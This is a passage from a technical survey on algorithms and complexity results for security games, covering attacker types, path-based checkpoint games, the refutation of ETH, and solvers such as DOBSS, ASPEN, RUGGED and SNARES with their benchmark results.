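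For the two groups of three targets, the list to test gives every target a coverage of 1, so the payoffs are 1 and 0. The defender's best strategy is to pick one of the six targets at random and leave it exposed. The value of the game is 5/6, so the list fails the test. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver had already shown how to turn a test of this kind into an algorithm that finds the best achievable point for any set of weights. With the defender's weights, that point is the best response.

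The basic game has an easy collection because it contains all sets of up to *k* targets, so the best response is to sort the weights and take the *k* largest.

When each schedule covers three targets, it can be hard to choose the *k* schedules that cover the greatest total weight. Suppose the defender has two resources, the six targets have weights 4, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 3, and the available schedules are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4}. The heaviest schedule is {1, 2, 4}, with weight 12, but adding a second schedule to it brings the total to at most 18. The other two schedules together reach 21. Comparing every pair is easy with three schedules, but the general problem, maximum coverage, is NP-hard.

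The best patrols can be easy to find even when there are exponentially many to choose from. US Coast Guard boats protect the Staten Island ferries as they move, and each boat's patrol is a path through a grid of places and times. Xu points out that finding the best *k* paths is a minimum-cost flow problem, which polynomial algorithms solve. Airport passenger screening is hard because each passenger needs several screening tools and the tools have limited capacity. Choosing whom to screen includes the NP-hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them.

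A particular game can be easier to solve than games on its collection are in general, because the theorem allows arbitrary payoffs. Xu gives an example with *n* points, each linked to every other. The links are the targets, and a guard at a point protects every link that meets there. If all links are worth the same, the defender can play optimally by stationing the guards at random, even though finding the best response to an attacker who chooses links with unequal probabilities is NP-hard.

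### Several attacks at once

Xu's equivalence assumes a single attacker with known payoffs who strikes one target. When the attacker is more complicated, finding the defender's best strategy can be hard even if computing the best response only requires sorting weights.

Korzhyk considers an attacker who strikes several targets at once, as terrorists did in the attacks of September 11, 2001 and in Mumbai in 2008. He proves that computing the defender's best commitment is then NP-hard, even with one resource. The proof is a reduction from the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

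Suppose the attacker makes three strikes and can choose among three valuable targets and three worthless ones. The attacker's expected payoffs at the valuable targets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, minus the coverage of each target, and the payoff at a worthless target is always 0. Coverage equal to a target's uncovered payoff is therefore just enough to divert a strike from it. The defender loses 10, 7 and 7 from strikes on the valuable targets, whether or not they are covered, and has one resource to divide among them. Protecting the first target takes 0.6 of the resource and saves 10, but the remaining 0.4 is not enough to divert another strike. Protecting the other two uses the whole resource and saves 14. In general, the defender has to choose which strikes to divert with a limited total of coverage, which is the knapsack problem.

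The knapsack problem is only weakly NP-hard, meaning it is hard only when the numbers are very long. Korzhyk found a practical algorithm for short numbers in the special case where coverage does not change the defender's loss.

If the attacker cannot observe the defender's odds, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, and Korzhyk found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The algorithm starts with a defender who has no resources, where the equilibrium is obvious, then gradually adds resources and adjusts both players' probabilities so that neither gains by deviating. With *n* targets, this takes at most 6*n* phases, each with a number of steps proportional to *n*. In a game with 300 targets and 10 resources on each side, each player has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ pure strategies, yet the algorithm finished in under a second. Clanin and Bhattacharya later found a method that they consider more intuitive.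 It takes time proportional to *n*³ and assumes that no two targets have the same payoffs.

### Attacker types

When there are several attacker types, the defender can guess which target each one will strike and find the best coverage for that guess with a single LP. Trying every guess solves the game. With eight terminals, there are 64 guesses for two types, 32,768 for five, and more than a billion for ten. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of types but exponential in the number of types.

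Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that computing the best strategy to commit to against several attacker types is NP-hard in general games. Security games have much more restricted payoffs, so this result left open whether they are NP-hard too. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) proved in *Catcher-Evader Games* that they are, even if the resources are interchangeable and each type strikes only one target. The game behind the Los Angeles airport program belongs to this class.

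Their proof turns a logical formula into a security game. Each variable becomes two targets, one for the variable and one for its negation, and the defender has one resource per variable. Leaving a target uncovered corresponds to making it true. There are also a bonus target, where a strike gives the defender 1, and a punishment target, where a strike is ruinous. The defender gets 0 from a strike anywhere else. The attacker types are all equally likely:

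- For each variable or negation, one type strikes the bonus target if the defender always covers the corresponding target, and otherwise strikes that target.
- For each variable, one type strikes the punishment target if the defender ever covers the variable and ever covers its negation.
- For each clause of the formula, one type strikes the punishment target if the defender sometimes covers each of the clause's targets.

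With *n* variables, the defender can send at most *n* types to the bonus target, because that takes *n* targets with full coverage. To do this and avoid the punishment, the defender must fully cover one target from each variable's pair and leave at least one target in every clause uncovered. The uncovered targets then give values that satisfy the formula. A formula with two variables and two clauses produces eight types, and the defender can get 2/8 if the formula is satisfiable and less if not. Unlike the knapsack result, this result establishes strong NP-hardness, so the problem remains hard even when the numbers are short.

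Finding a Nash equilibrium of these security games may be easier than computing the best commitment, which would reverse the usual order. In an ordinary two-player game with a full payoff table, computing the best commitment takes polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium.

Li and colleagues extended Korzhyk's approach of adding resources gradually. Each iteration of their algorithm solves a minimum-cost flow problem, which takes polynomial time, but their bound on the number of iterations is exponential, about 2 × 10⁴⁹ for ten types and ten targets. In experiments on random games with equal numbers of types and targets, the number of iterations grew only about linearly and the time per iteration about cubically. They could not find a family of games that makes the algorithm slow, or prove that none exists.

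In *Open problem* (October 2026), Conitzer asks whether there is a polynomial algorithm for Nash equilibrium in security games with attacker types, a question he first wrote down for a research programme in 2015. He describes the existing algorithm as "seemingly fast". He also reports that equilibria in typical games of this kind appear to be interchangeable, so a defender need not worry about preparing for the wrong one, and credits this result to ChatGPT-6 Astra.

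### Payoffs that depend on combinations

In all these games, the payoff from striking two targets is the sum of the payoffs from striking each one alone. This assumption can be badly wrong for infrastructure, where losing either of two power lines may be a nuisance but losing both blacks out a city.

If every combination of targets can have its own payoff, the number of payoffs grows exponentially with the number of targets. Thirty targets have more than a billion combinations, so just writing down the game takes more than a billion numbers. Wang, Liu and Shroff (2017), in *Non-additive Security Games*, look for cases with a shorter description. They give each combination a "common utility", the part of its payoff that its smaller combinations do not account for. If two power lines are worth 3 each to the attacker but 10 together, the pair's common utility is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. The pair then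 acts as a virtual third target worth 4, which the attacker hits only by striking both lines successfully.

A game is compact if only polynomially many combinations of targets have a nonzero common utility. With 30 targets that interact only in pairs, 465 numbers are enough, 30 for single targets and 435 for pairs. A fast algorithm needs a short description like this, but some games that have one are still hard to solve. Wang and colleagues proved that, under a mild restriction, solving a compact game is as hard as solving a version of the defender's best-response problem, up to polynomial factors. This problem involves products of yes-or-no variables, since the value of protecting one target can depend on whether another is protected. It is NP-hard in general, though they found polynomial algorithms for some kinds of network.

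### Attacks along paths

An attacker may have to travel through a network to reach a target, while the defender places checkpoints on its links. On a street grid of 20 by 20 blocks, there are about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners. As with the defender's assignments, the number of routes does not prove that the game is hard, since finding a shortest route through a network is easy even when there are this many.

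How often each link has a checkpoint no longer determines the payoffs. Suppose a route has two links and each has a checkpoint half the time. If the checkpoints always appear on the same days, the defender catches the attacker half the time. If they appear on alternate days, the defender always catches the attacker. The defender therefore has to plan which checkpoints appear together. Even if the defender knows how likely the attacker is to take each route, placing a few checkpoints to stop as many attacks as possible is a maximum coverage problem, because each checkpoint covers all the routes that pass through it.

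Xu's theorem does not apply to these games. Xu notes that they belong to a broader class, games with non-linear payoffs and a short description, which is EXP-hard to solve even when the games are zero-sum. An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The hardness result concerns the class as a whole, and particular path games can be much easier.

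*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) describes an easier case in computer security. An attacker tries to break through a network of controls, such as login screens, and can switch to another route after a failure. Each attempt takes time, and repeated failures lock the attacker out of that control. The defender divides a fixed budget of delay among the controls. The attacker's reward shrinks with the time taken, so a plan must specify what to do after every sequence of successes and failures. There are exponentially many such plans.

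The network must be series-parallel, meaning that it can be built by repeatedly joining smaller pieces end to end or side by side. Tan and colleagues proved that an optimal strategy for the attacker is then to compute a score for each available control and always attempt the one with the highest score. The score extends the Gittins index, a classic rule for choosing among gambles whose odds change with play, and takes polynomial time to compute.

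They also give an example of the danger of simplifying the network instead. The attacker can either break one slow, reliable control or break a shared control to reach 20 quick but unreliable ones. If a planner treats the 20 routes as separate, each with its own copy of the shared control, the attacker's best option appears to be the slow control, worth 0.082. In the real network, the attacker can get 0.177 by breaking the shared control once and then trying the others in turn. A defender who relied on the simplified network would underestimate the threat by more than half.

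For any division of the delay, the rule gives the attacker's best response. The defender then has to minimise a convex function, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. Tan and colleagues do this by adjusting the delays step by step. Their result does not make checkpoint games easy, because in those games the defender draws a random assignment instead of setting delays.

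### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to show how slow the best algorithm must be, because an NP-hardness proof does not establish this. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines ETH as the assumption that, for some constant *c* greater than 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in 2^(*cn*) steps, times a polynomial in the formula's length.

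For example, the argument for attacker types turns a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses into a game with 2*n* + 2 targets and 3*n* + *m* types, so the game grows only in proportion to the formula. An algorithm that solved such games in subexponential time would also solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, which would contradict ETH. Anyone who accepts ETH therefore has reason to believe that the worst of these games require exponential time.

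In October 2026 ETH turned out to be false. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the running time of one of the new algorithms as 2 to the power O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)). That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is still about 0.97*n* for a million variables. Even this small improvement contradicts ETH, which the argument assumed. Security games with many attacker types may still take exponential time, but ETH can no longer support that claim.

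*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. The paper proves that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^(1 − ε)) for any constant ε above 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds *n* to any fixed power below 1. The hypothesis is unproven, but if it is true, solving games with *N* targets and types still takes more than 2^(*N*^0.99) steps in the worst case, which rules out any large improvement on exponential time.

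None of the NP-hardness results in this field assumed ETH, and P versus NP is still open, so these results are unaffected. The EXP-hardness of games with non-linear payoffs does not depend on P versus NP.

Some problems related to security games gain faster algorithms in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation gives subexponential algorithms for a family of problems that includes independent set and vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network. The paper found no such gain for several problems whose solutions must be connected, because expressing connectedness in 3-SAT takes so many extra variables that the saving disappears. A patrol that must follow one continuous route has a similar constraint.

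The reductions described here turn formulas into games, so a better game solver would help solve formulas. They don't provide a way to solve the games faster, even with a better formula solver.

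## How exact solvers handle huge strategy sets

Many versions of the security game are NP-hard, but researchers have built exact solvers that work on large instances. *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) describes one called SNARES, which placed ten checkpoints on the roads of Mumbai in 27 seconds, although there are about 10³⁶ ways to place them. With five checkpoints there are only about 10¹⁹ placements, but SNARES took 20 minutes. Its running time depends less on how many strategies exist than on how many it must examine to prove that none of the others is better.

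### Branch and bound: DOBSS

DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), the solver behind the Los Angeles airport program, handles games with several attacker types. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, wrote the whole game as one mixed-integer program with three groups of variables:

- the probability of each of the defender's assignments;
- a switch for each attacker type and target, equal to 1 if that type strikes that target and 0 if not;
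- each type's expected payoff.

Each type has exactly one switch set to 1. As in ERASER, a constraint requires that switch to mark a target where the type's payoff is highest, and a large constant cancels the requirement wherever the switch is 0.

The defender's expected payoff contains products of assignment probabilities and switches, which a linear solver cannot handle. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, the joint probability that the defender uses a given assignment and a given type strikes a given target. Once a type's switches are all 0 or 1, its joint probabilities are zero except at the target it strikes, where they equal the defender's assignment probabilities. Further constraints ensure that every type faces the same mixture of assignments.

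Solvers set the switches by branch and bound. The solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the program into an LP. Loosening a constraint cannot lower the best value, so the LP gives an upper bound on what the defender can achieve. If a switch comes out fractional, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with that switch fixed at 1 and the other with it fixed at 0, and repeats the process in each. It discards a branch if its upper bound is no better than the best solution found so far with every switch at 0 or 1.

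The bounds can be very loose. In the five-terminal game, a constant of 14 is just large enough to work. The first LP guards terminals 1 and 2 half the time and terminals 3 and 4 the other half, and sets the switches for terminals 1 and 3 to 0.5 each. In its solution, the attacker strikes each of those two terminals only when the dogs are there, so every strike fails and the upper bound is 1, the best payoff in the table. A real attacker would not strike terminal 3, which offers 4 when terminal 1 offers 5. The LP allows it because a switch at 0.5 leaves half the constant as slack, which permits a shortfall of up to 7.

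If the solver tries the terminals in order, the search goes like this:

| Terminal the attacker strikes | Defender's best payoff | Best so far | Upper bound for terminals not yet tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.4 | −3.4 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 1 |
| 3 | −4.0 | −3.0 | 1 |
| 4 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −4.6 |

The bound stays at 1 until only terminal 5 is left, so the solver cannot skip any terminal. In larger games it can usually skip some branches, and Paruchuri and colleagues note that branch and bound seldom explores the entire tree.

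With one attacker type, even a full search takes only one LP per target, plus the LPs for the bounds. With more types, each complete branch must fix a target for every type. The number of binary variables grows linearly with the number of types, but the number of ways to set them grows exponentially.

The earlier exact method, which solves one LP per response, has the same number of cases as DOBSS but a much larger program for each, because it must first merge the types into a single attacker. Each pure strategy of that attacker names a target for every type. With *Q* targets and *L* types, the method solves exactly *Q* to the power *L* LPs, each with that many constraints. DOBSS keeps the types separate, so its LPs stay small, and it can discard branches.

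Paruchuri and colleagues tested both methods on a game in which a patrol robot visits two houses in some order and a robber, who may be any of up to 14 types, picks a house. They ran 20 random games of each size on a desktop computer and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes.

| Houses | One LP per response | DOBSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 types in about 1,000 seconds | 14 types in under 0.1 seconds |
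| 3 | up to 7 types | 14 types in under 10 seconds |
| 4 | up to 5 types | 14 types within 400 seconds |
| 5 | too slow to test | up to 12 types |
| 6 | too slow to test | up to 9 types |
| 7 | too slow to test | up to 8 types |

Almost every game beyond the limits in the last three rows ran out of time. The game with seven houses and eight types is small by most standards, with only 42 routes for the robot and a program of 2,352 joint probabilities and 56 switches. But the switches have 5.8 million possible settings, and adding one more type multiplies that number by seven.

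The researchers also tested ASAP, a heuristic that allows the defender only limited randomisation. The exact solver, DOBSS, was faster in every larger setting, and ASAP took 62 percent longer on average. ASAP also classified up to a fifth of the six- and seven-house games as having no solution, although every such game has one.

DOBSS worked well enough for the airport. By January 2009, police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR, which used DOBSS, according to Jain, Tsai and colleagues. But DOBSS needs a variable for every assignment, so it could not finish solving the larger air-marshal game.

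### Column generation: ASPEN

In a zero-sum game with *n* targets, the defender needs at most *n* + 1 of the possible assignments. Column generation finds a good set without listing the rest. The name comes from the LP's table of coefficients, in which each assignment is a column.

1. Choose a few assignments to start with.
2. Solve the LP using only those assignments. This small LP is the master problem.
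3. Use the solution to give each target a weight, which measures how much more coverage there would help the defender.
4. Among all possible assignments, find the one that covers the greatest total weight.
5. If it would improve the master problem's value, add it and go back to step 2. If not, the current mixture is optimal.

The search in step 4 covers every assignment, so if it finds no improvement, none exists. This step is the defender's best-response problem, which Xu proved is as hard as solving the game.

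Jain, Kardeş and colleagues (2010) illustrate the method with a small air-marshal game in *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*. Five flights form a ring, and each marshal can take any two neighbouring flights. No flight may carry more than one marshal, so only two of the three marshals can fly, which leaves one flight uncovered. The defender gets 1 if the attacker strikes a covered flight and −5 if the flight is uncovered, and the attacker gets the opposite.

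Suppose the master problem starts with only the assignment that exposes flight 5. The attacker strikes flight 5, so that flight gets all the weight, and the search returns an assignment that covers it. Each later round adds an assignment that covers every flight exposed so far.

| Flights exposed by the assignments in the mixture | Probability of each assignment | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|
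| 5 | 1 | −5 |
| 4, 5 | 1/2 | −2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1/3 | −1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/5 | −0.2 |

In the last row all five flights have equal weight, and no assignment can cover more than four of them, so the procedure stops. For this game, ERASER-C returns full coverage of all five flights, which no assignment can provide.

ASPEN (Accelerated SPars ENgine), a solver by Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, applies column generation to general-sum games. It runs the procedure separately for each target the attacker might strike, because the LP differs for each one. The weights then reflect both the defender's payoff and the attacker's incentives. More coverage of the target under consideration raises the defender's payoff but makes that target less attractive to the attacker. Coverage also helps at the other targets, by keeping the attacker from preferring them.

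To find the best new assignment, ASPEN builds a network in which each unit of flow is one marshal. Each kind of marshal has its own source, and each schedule is a separate path from a source to a shared endpoint, with one link for each flight. An extra path carries unassigned marshals. Each link has a cost based on its flight's weight, so the minimum-cost flow gives the best assignment.

Polynomial-time algorithms solve ordinary flow problems of this kind, and when the capacities are whole numbers, the answers are too. ASPEN's network needs an extra rule that at most one marshal may take each flight, because the same flight can appear on many paths. With this rule, the answers may no longer be whole numbers. In the ring of five flights, sending half a marshal along each of the five schedules obeys every rule and covers every flight, which is the same mistake ERASER-C makes. The solver must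 therefore require whole numbers of marshals. When schedules have three or more flights, choosing non-overlapping schedules with the greatest total weight is an NP-hard problem called set packing.

Branch and price is column generation inside branch and bound. To decide which targets to examine, ASPEN first solves a simplified game without the schedule constraints, in which every marshal can cover as many flights as the longest schedule contains and can spread that coverage freely. This defender does at least as well as the real one, so the simplified game gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff for each target. It also rules out some targets that no real strategy could lead the attacker to strike.

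ASPEN then works through the remaining targets from the highest bound down. Suppose three targets have bounds of −2, −3.5 and −5. If column generation finds that the first is worth −3, the solver can stop, since neither of the others can beat −3.

These bounds greatly reduce the number of assignments ASPEN has to generate. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues compared it with a standard version of branch and price, which gets its bounds by letting the switches take fractional values. In games with 200 targets, 600 schedules and 10 marshals, ASPEN needed an average of 126 assignments, while the standard version had generated 1,532 when the researchers stopped its runs at 30 minutes. ASPEN was also up to six times faster than ERASER-C on the two-flight schedules that ERASER-C handles correctly, which surprised ASPEN's designers because it solves a more general problem. ERASER-C's times include turning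 its coverages into a mixture of assignments, which the air marshals would need in any case.

The larger tests had 200 targets and 1,000 schedules, with up to 2.6 × 10²³ assignments for 10 marshals. The table shows how many assignments ASPEN generated, averaged over 10 games.

| Marshals | 3 flights per schedule | 4 flights per schedule | 5 flights per schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 456 | 518 | 658 |
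| 10 | 510 | 733 | 941 |
| 15 | 649 | 920 | 1,092 |
| 20 | 937 | 1,114 | 1,124 |

The running time rose and fell with these numbers and had little to do with the number of possible assignments. With five flights per schedule, going from 10 marshals to 20 hardly changed these numbers or the running time. The slowest of these games took around two hours to solve, and games with 2,000 schedules could take several hours.

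ASPEN avoids listing assignments, but it still lists schedules, because each schedule is a path in its network. One hundred flights can form up to 100,000 schedules of three flights each, a hundred times as many as in these tests. The air marshals' full domestic problem has tens of thousands of flights a day, so it is far larger than the problems ASPEN solved in 2010.

### Double oracle: RUGGED and SNARES

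Column generation relies on the attacker having a short list of targets, but in a checkpoint game on a road network, both the attacker's routes and the defender's placements are too numerous to list.

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, generates strategies for both players. An oracle here is a routine that computes a best response. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, used it in a solver called RUGGED, which works as follows:

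1. Choose a few checkpoint placements and a few routes.
2. Solve the zero-sum game restricted to them, which takes one small LP and gives a mixed strategy for each player.
3. Find the defender's best placement against the attacker's mixed strategy, out of all placements.
4. Find the attacker's best route against the defender's mixed strategy, out of all routes.
5. Add both to the restricted game and go back to step 2. Stop when neither is an improvement.

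Suppose an attacker lands at a harbour. A north road leads to the station, a south road leads to the hotel, and a link road joins the hotel to the station. A successful strike is worth 6 at the station and 3 at the hotel, and the defender has one checkpoint. The algorithm starts with one defender strategy, a checkpoint on the north road, and one attacker strategy, the route to the hotel.

| Round | Checkpoints considered | Routes considered | Attacker expects | Defender's best reply | Attacker's best reply |
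|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | hotel | 3 | south road, attacker gets 0 | station through the hotel, gets 6 |
| 2 | north, south | hotel; station through the hotel | 0 | no improvement | station by the north road, gets 6 |
| 3 | north, south | all three | 3 | no improvement | no improvement |

The defender's optimal strategy is to put the checkpoint on the north road half the time and the south road the other half. The algorithm never added a checkpoint on the link road to its strategy set, but the best-response search in the last round proved that it would not help.

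The replies also show how far the current strategy might be from the optimum, so a defender who runs out of time can stop early and still know how good the strategy is. In round 1, the defender's best reply holds the attacker to 0 and the attacker's best reply earns 6, so the value of the full game lies between 0 and 6. In one of Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues' tests, RUGGED needed 310 rounds to find the optimum but only about 210 to find a strategy whose error was at most 1 percent of the highest target value.

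Both best-response problems are NP-hard in these games. The defender's is the maximum coverage problem. The attacker's would be a shortest-route problem if each road's checkpoint appeared independently of the others. But the defender draws whole placements, so meeting a second checkpoint from the same placement does the attacker no further harm, and the risks of individual roads do not simply add up.

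Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the attacker's problem is NP-hard by converting a 3-SAT formula into a road network that forms a chain of junctions. Each clause has three parallel stretches of road, labelled with its three terms, and each variable has two, labelled with the variable and its negation. The defender picks one label at random and blocks every stretch that carries it. With *n* variables there are 2*n* labels, and any route uses at least one label for each variable, so the defender catches the attacker at least half the time. The probability is exactly one half only if the route never uses both labels of the same variable, and the labels on such a route give values that satisfy the formula.

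RUGGED solves a mixed-integer program for each best response, and in the tests these programs took far longer than the LPs. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues ran it on maps of southern Mumbai, with coastal landing points and targets chosen with the 2008 attacks in mind. The largest map had 252 junctions, at least 10¹² routes and about 10¹⁰ ways to place four checkpoints. RUGGED found the optimal strategy for this map in about nine and a half hours.

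SNARES keeps the double oracle loop but first looks for better responses with quick methods, and runs the exact oracles only when those fail. For the defender, the quick method puts a checkpoint on the road that carries the most weighted traffic, removes the routes this blocks, and repeats. The resulting placement prevents at least 63 percent of the harm that the best placement would prevent. For the attacker, the quick method is a version of the standard shortest-route algorithm that keeps track of which placements a route has already met. SNARES stops only when the exact oracles find no improvement, so its answer is still optimal, up to a small numerical tolerance.

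SNARES also starts with better strategies. With only one target, the best defence is to spread the checkpoints evenly over its minimum cut, the smallest set of roads whose closure would isolate it. SNARES takes its first placements from the minimum cut around the most valuable target and adds the attacker's best route against each. In random networks of 50 junctions, this start reduced RUGGED's time from 330 seconds to 77, and a random start increased it to 435. The quick responses helped even more, cutting the time to 4.5 seconds without any special start. SNARES needed the exact oracle in only 16 percent of rounds for the attacker and 2 percent for the defender.

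The table gives times in seconds on the Mumbai maps. The RUGGED times come from the 2011 paper and a different computer, but the difference in hardware explains at most a small part of the gap.

| Checkpoints | RUGGED, 45 junctions | SNARES, 45 junctions | RUGGED, 129 junctions | SNARES, 129 junctions | RUGGED, 252 junctions | SNARES, 252 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 17 | 3.8 |
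| 2 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 33 | 3.0 | 626 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 23 | 7.5 | 486 | 11 | 2,014 | 16 |
| 4 | 33 | 7.7 | 3,140 | 21 | 34,345 | 31 |

SNARES also solved the game for the whole city, which has 9,503 junctions and 20,416 roads. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, about two hours for five and 101 seconds for fifteen.

Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues (2016), in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction*, wrote their own version of SNARES and ran it on Mumbai with the same numbers of checkpoints and targets. With five checkpoints, it often failed to finish overnight. Their map was larger, with 21,132 junctions, and their code may have been slower, so the result does not contradict the 2013 times. They also found that moving the landing points and targets could change the running time greatly, so an average is a poor guide for a police force planning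 for its own city.

Their alternative, MiCANS, lets the defender use only the roads in a few minimum cuts and merges the junctions that the other roads connect. The resulting game is small enough to solve exactly. Every Mumbai run with those settings took 10 to 30 seconds. However, the optimal strategy may need a road that MiCANS left out. On 7,412 small random grid networks, MiCANS matched the optimum in all but 70, and in the worst case the expected damage was 13 percent higher.

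### The number of rounds

Column generation and double oracle always finish, because each round adds a new strategy and there are only finitely many, but they may have to add nearly all of them. Suppose two players each choose a whole number from 1 to *N*. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players choose *N*, so double oracle finishes immediately if it starts there. If it starts with both players choosing 1, it goes through every number, because the best response to 1 is 2, the best response to 2 is 3, and so on. If each player picks a number by setting 30 on–off switches, the game is still easy to describe, but the algorithm needs more than a billion rounds when it starts at 1.

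Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the algorithm can take exponentially many rounds in extensive-form games and partially observable stochastic games. Extensive-form games unfold as a tree of moves, as poker does. In partially observable stochastic games, players act repeatedly in a changing situation that they see only in part. The bound for partially observable stochastic games holds however the algorithm chooses among several equilibria of the restricted game or several best responses, but the proof for extensive-form games assumes that it makes the least helpful choices.

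The theorem shows that the double oracle method can need exponentially many rounds on some games. Neither class of games it covers is the checkpoint game, so RUGGED and SNARES might never need that many, but nobody has proved a polynomial bound for road networks. In practice the algorithm often converges quickly, as it did in Mumbai.

In games that unfold as a tree, it can help to add sequences of moves in each round instead of complete strategies, as in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*. A complete strategy specifies a move for every situation that might arise, and a few sequences can be combined into many complete strategies.

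When the attacker simply picks a target, the ellipsoid method, which Korzhyk and Xu use in their proofs, needs only polynomially many calls to a best-response routine. But it is usually too slow in practice, and Xu points to column generation as a practical way to carry out the same reduction. Column generation tends to need few rounds, but the number of rounds has no polynomial bound.

Even a short run has to solve the best-response problem, which is NP-hard for long schedules and for road networks. Quick heuristics can replace the exact search in most rounds, but in the last round SNARES must run the exact oracle for both players. If neither can improve, the strategy is optimal.

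## How solving time is measured, and what makes a game hard

SNARES was much slower with five checkpoints in Mumbai than with fifteen, so a single solving time is a poor guide to a solver's speed. Researchers usually plot average solving time against the number of targets instead. The shape of that curve depends partly on the solver, but also on the scale of the axes, the time limit at which the researchers stopped slow runs, and the games they chose to test.

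### Reading a plot of solving time

The times on one plot may run from a thousandth of a second to an hour, so the time axis is usually logarithmic, where each step up multiplies the time by ten. Exponential growth is a straight line on this axis, because every added target multiplies the time by the same factor. Polynomial growth is a curve that gradually flattens. If the axis for targets is also logarithmic, polynomial growth becomes a straight line and exponential growth curves upwards. Logarithmic axes also make moderate differences look small, so a solver that takes twice as long as another is less than a third of a step above it.

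Most tests have a time limit, which can make the average solving time look too low. Suppose nine games out of ten take 10 seconds and the tenth takes ten hours. The average is about an hour. If the researchers stop every run at 30 minutes and record the slow one as 30 minutes, the average drops to about three minutes. If they leave it out, the average is 10 seconds. A curve that levels off just below the time limit is more likely to reflect stopped runs than a solver that handles large games well. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares several methods for games with more than two players, and two of them reached the time limit on 77 and 76 of the 96 test games. An average over the games they finished would describe only the easiest fifth or so.

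Measured solving time may also leave out the slowest step. In some cybersecurity games the payoffs come from simulations, and according to *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026), measuring them is the slow part. The paper's method needs only a fraction of the measurements, as few as 5 percent in some tests, which can save more time than a faster equilibrium solver would.

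In many plots, the defender's resources stay fixed while the number of targets grows. Ten resources can cover half of 20 targets but only a twentieth of 200, so the larger games are also much more thinly defended, and both changes affect solving time.

### The deployment-to-saturation ratio

Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe (2012), in *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games*, found that the ratio of deployment to saturation predicts which games take longest to solve across different kinds of game, whereas the number of resources and the number of resources per target do not. Deployment is the number of resources the defender has, and saturation is the smallest number beyond which extra resources bring no further benefit. If each dog team guards one terminal, saturation is the number of terminals, so two teams at five terminals have a ratio of 0.4. For patrols that tour several sites,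 deployment is the longest tour the rules allow, and saturation is the tour length at which the patrols can reach every site.

Jain and colleagues tested games with single-target resources and several attacker types, air-marshal games with schedules, and patrols with a limited tour length. They used eight algorithms and five underlying solvers, and averaged each time over 100 games with random payoffs. Solving time rose and then fell as the ratio went from 0 to 1, peaking between 0.48 and 0.54. Resources come in whole numbers, so a ratio of exactly 0.5 was not always possible, but the slowest games were always at the closest available value.

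| Game | Solver | Resources at the peak | Saturation | Time at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 targets, 2 attacker types | one LP per response | 8 | 15 | 27.9 seconds |
| 75 targets, 2 attacker types | ERASER | 37 | 75 | 1.8 seconds |
| 500 schedules of 2 flights | ASPEN | 20 | 40 | 6.4 seconds |
| 500 schedules of 4 flights | ASPEN | 10 | 20 | 28.9 seconds |

The two ASPEN games have the same number of flights, but one is hardest with 20 marshals and the other with 10, because the game with longer schedules reaches saturation with fewer marshals.

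The number of possible assignments explains part of the pattern. Fifteen targets allow 6,435 assignments of eight resources but only 455 of three, so a solver that lists every assignment has the longest list when the defender can cover about half the targets. ERASER doesn't list assignments, and its program has the same number of variables however many resources the defender has, but it was still slowest near the halfway point.

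Jain and colleagues explain the peak by analogy with 3-SAT. When the number of conditions per variable in a random formula passes about 4.26, the formula abruptly goes from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. This switch is called a phase transition, and the formulas near it take solvers longest. To find a similar switch in security games, they turned the optimisation into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the defender can secure a payoff of at least *D*. They set *D* to the median optimal payoff among games with a ratio of 0.5.

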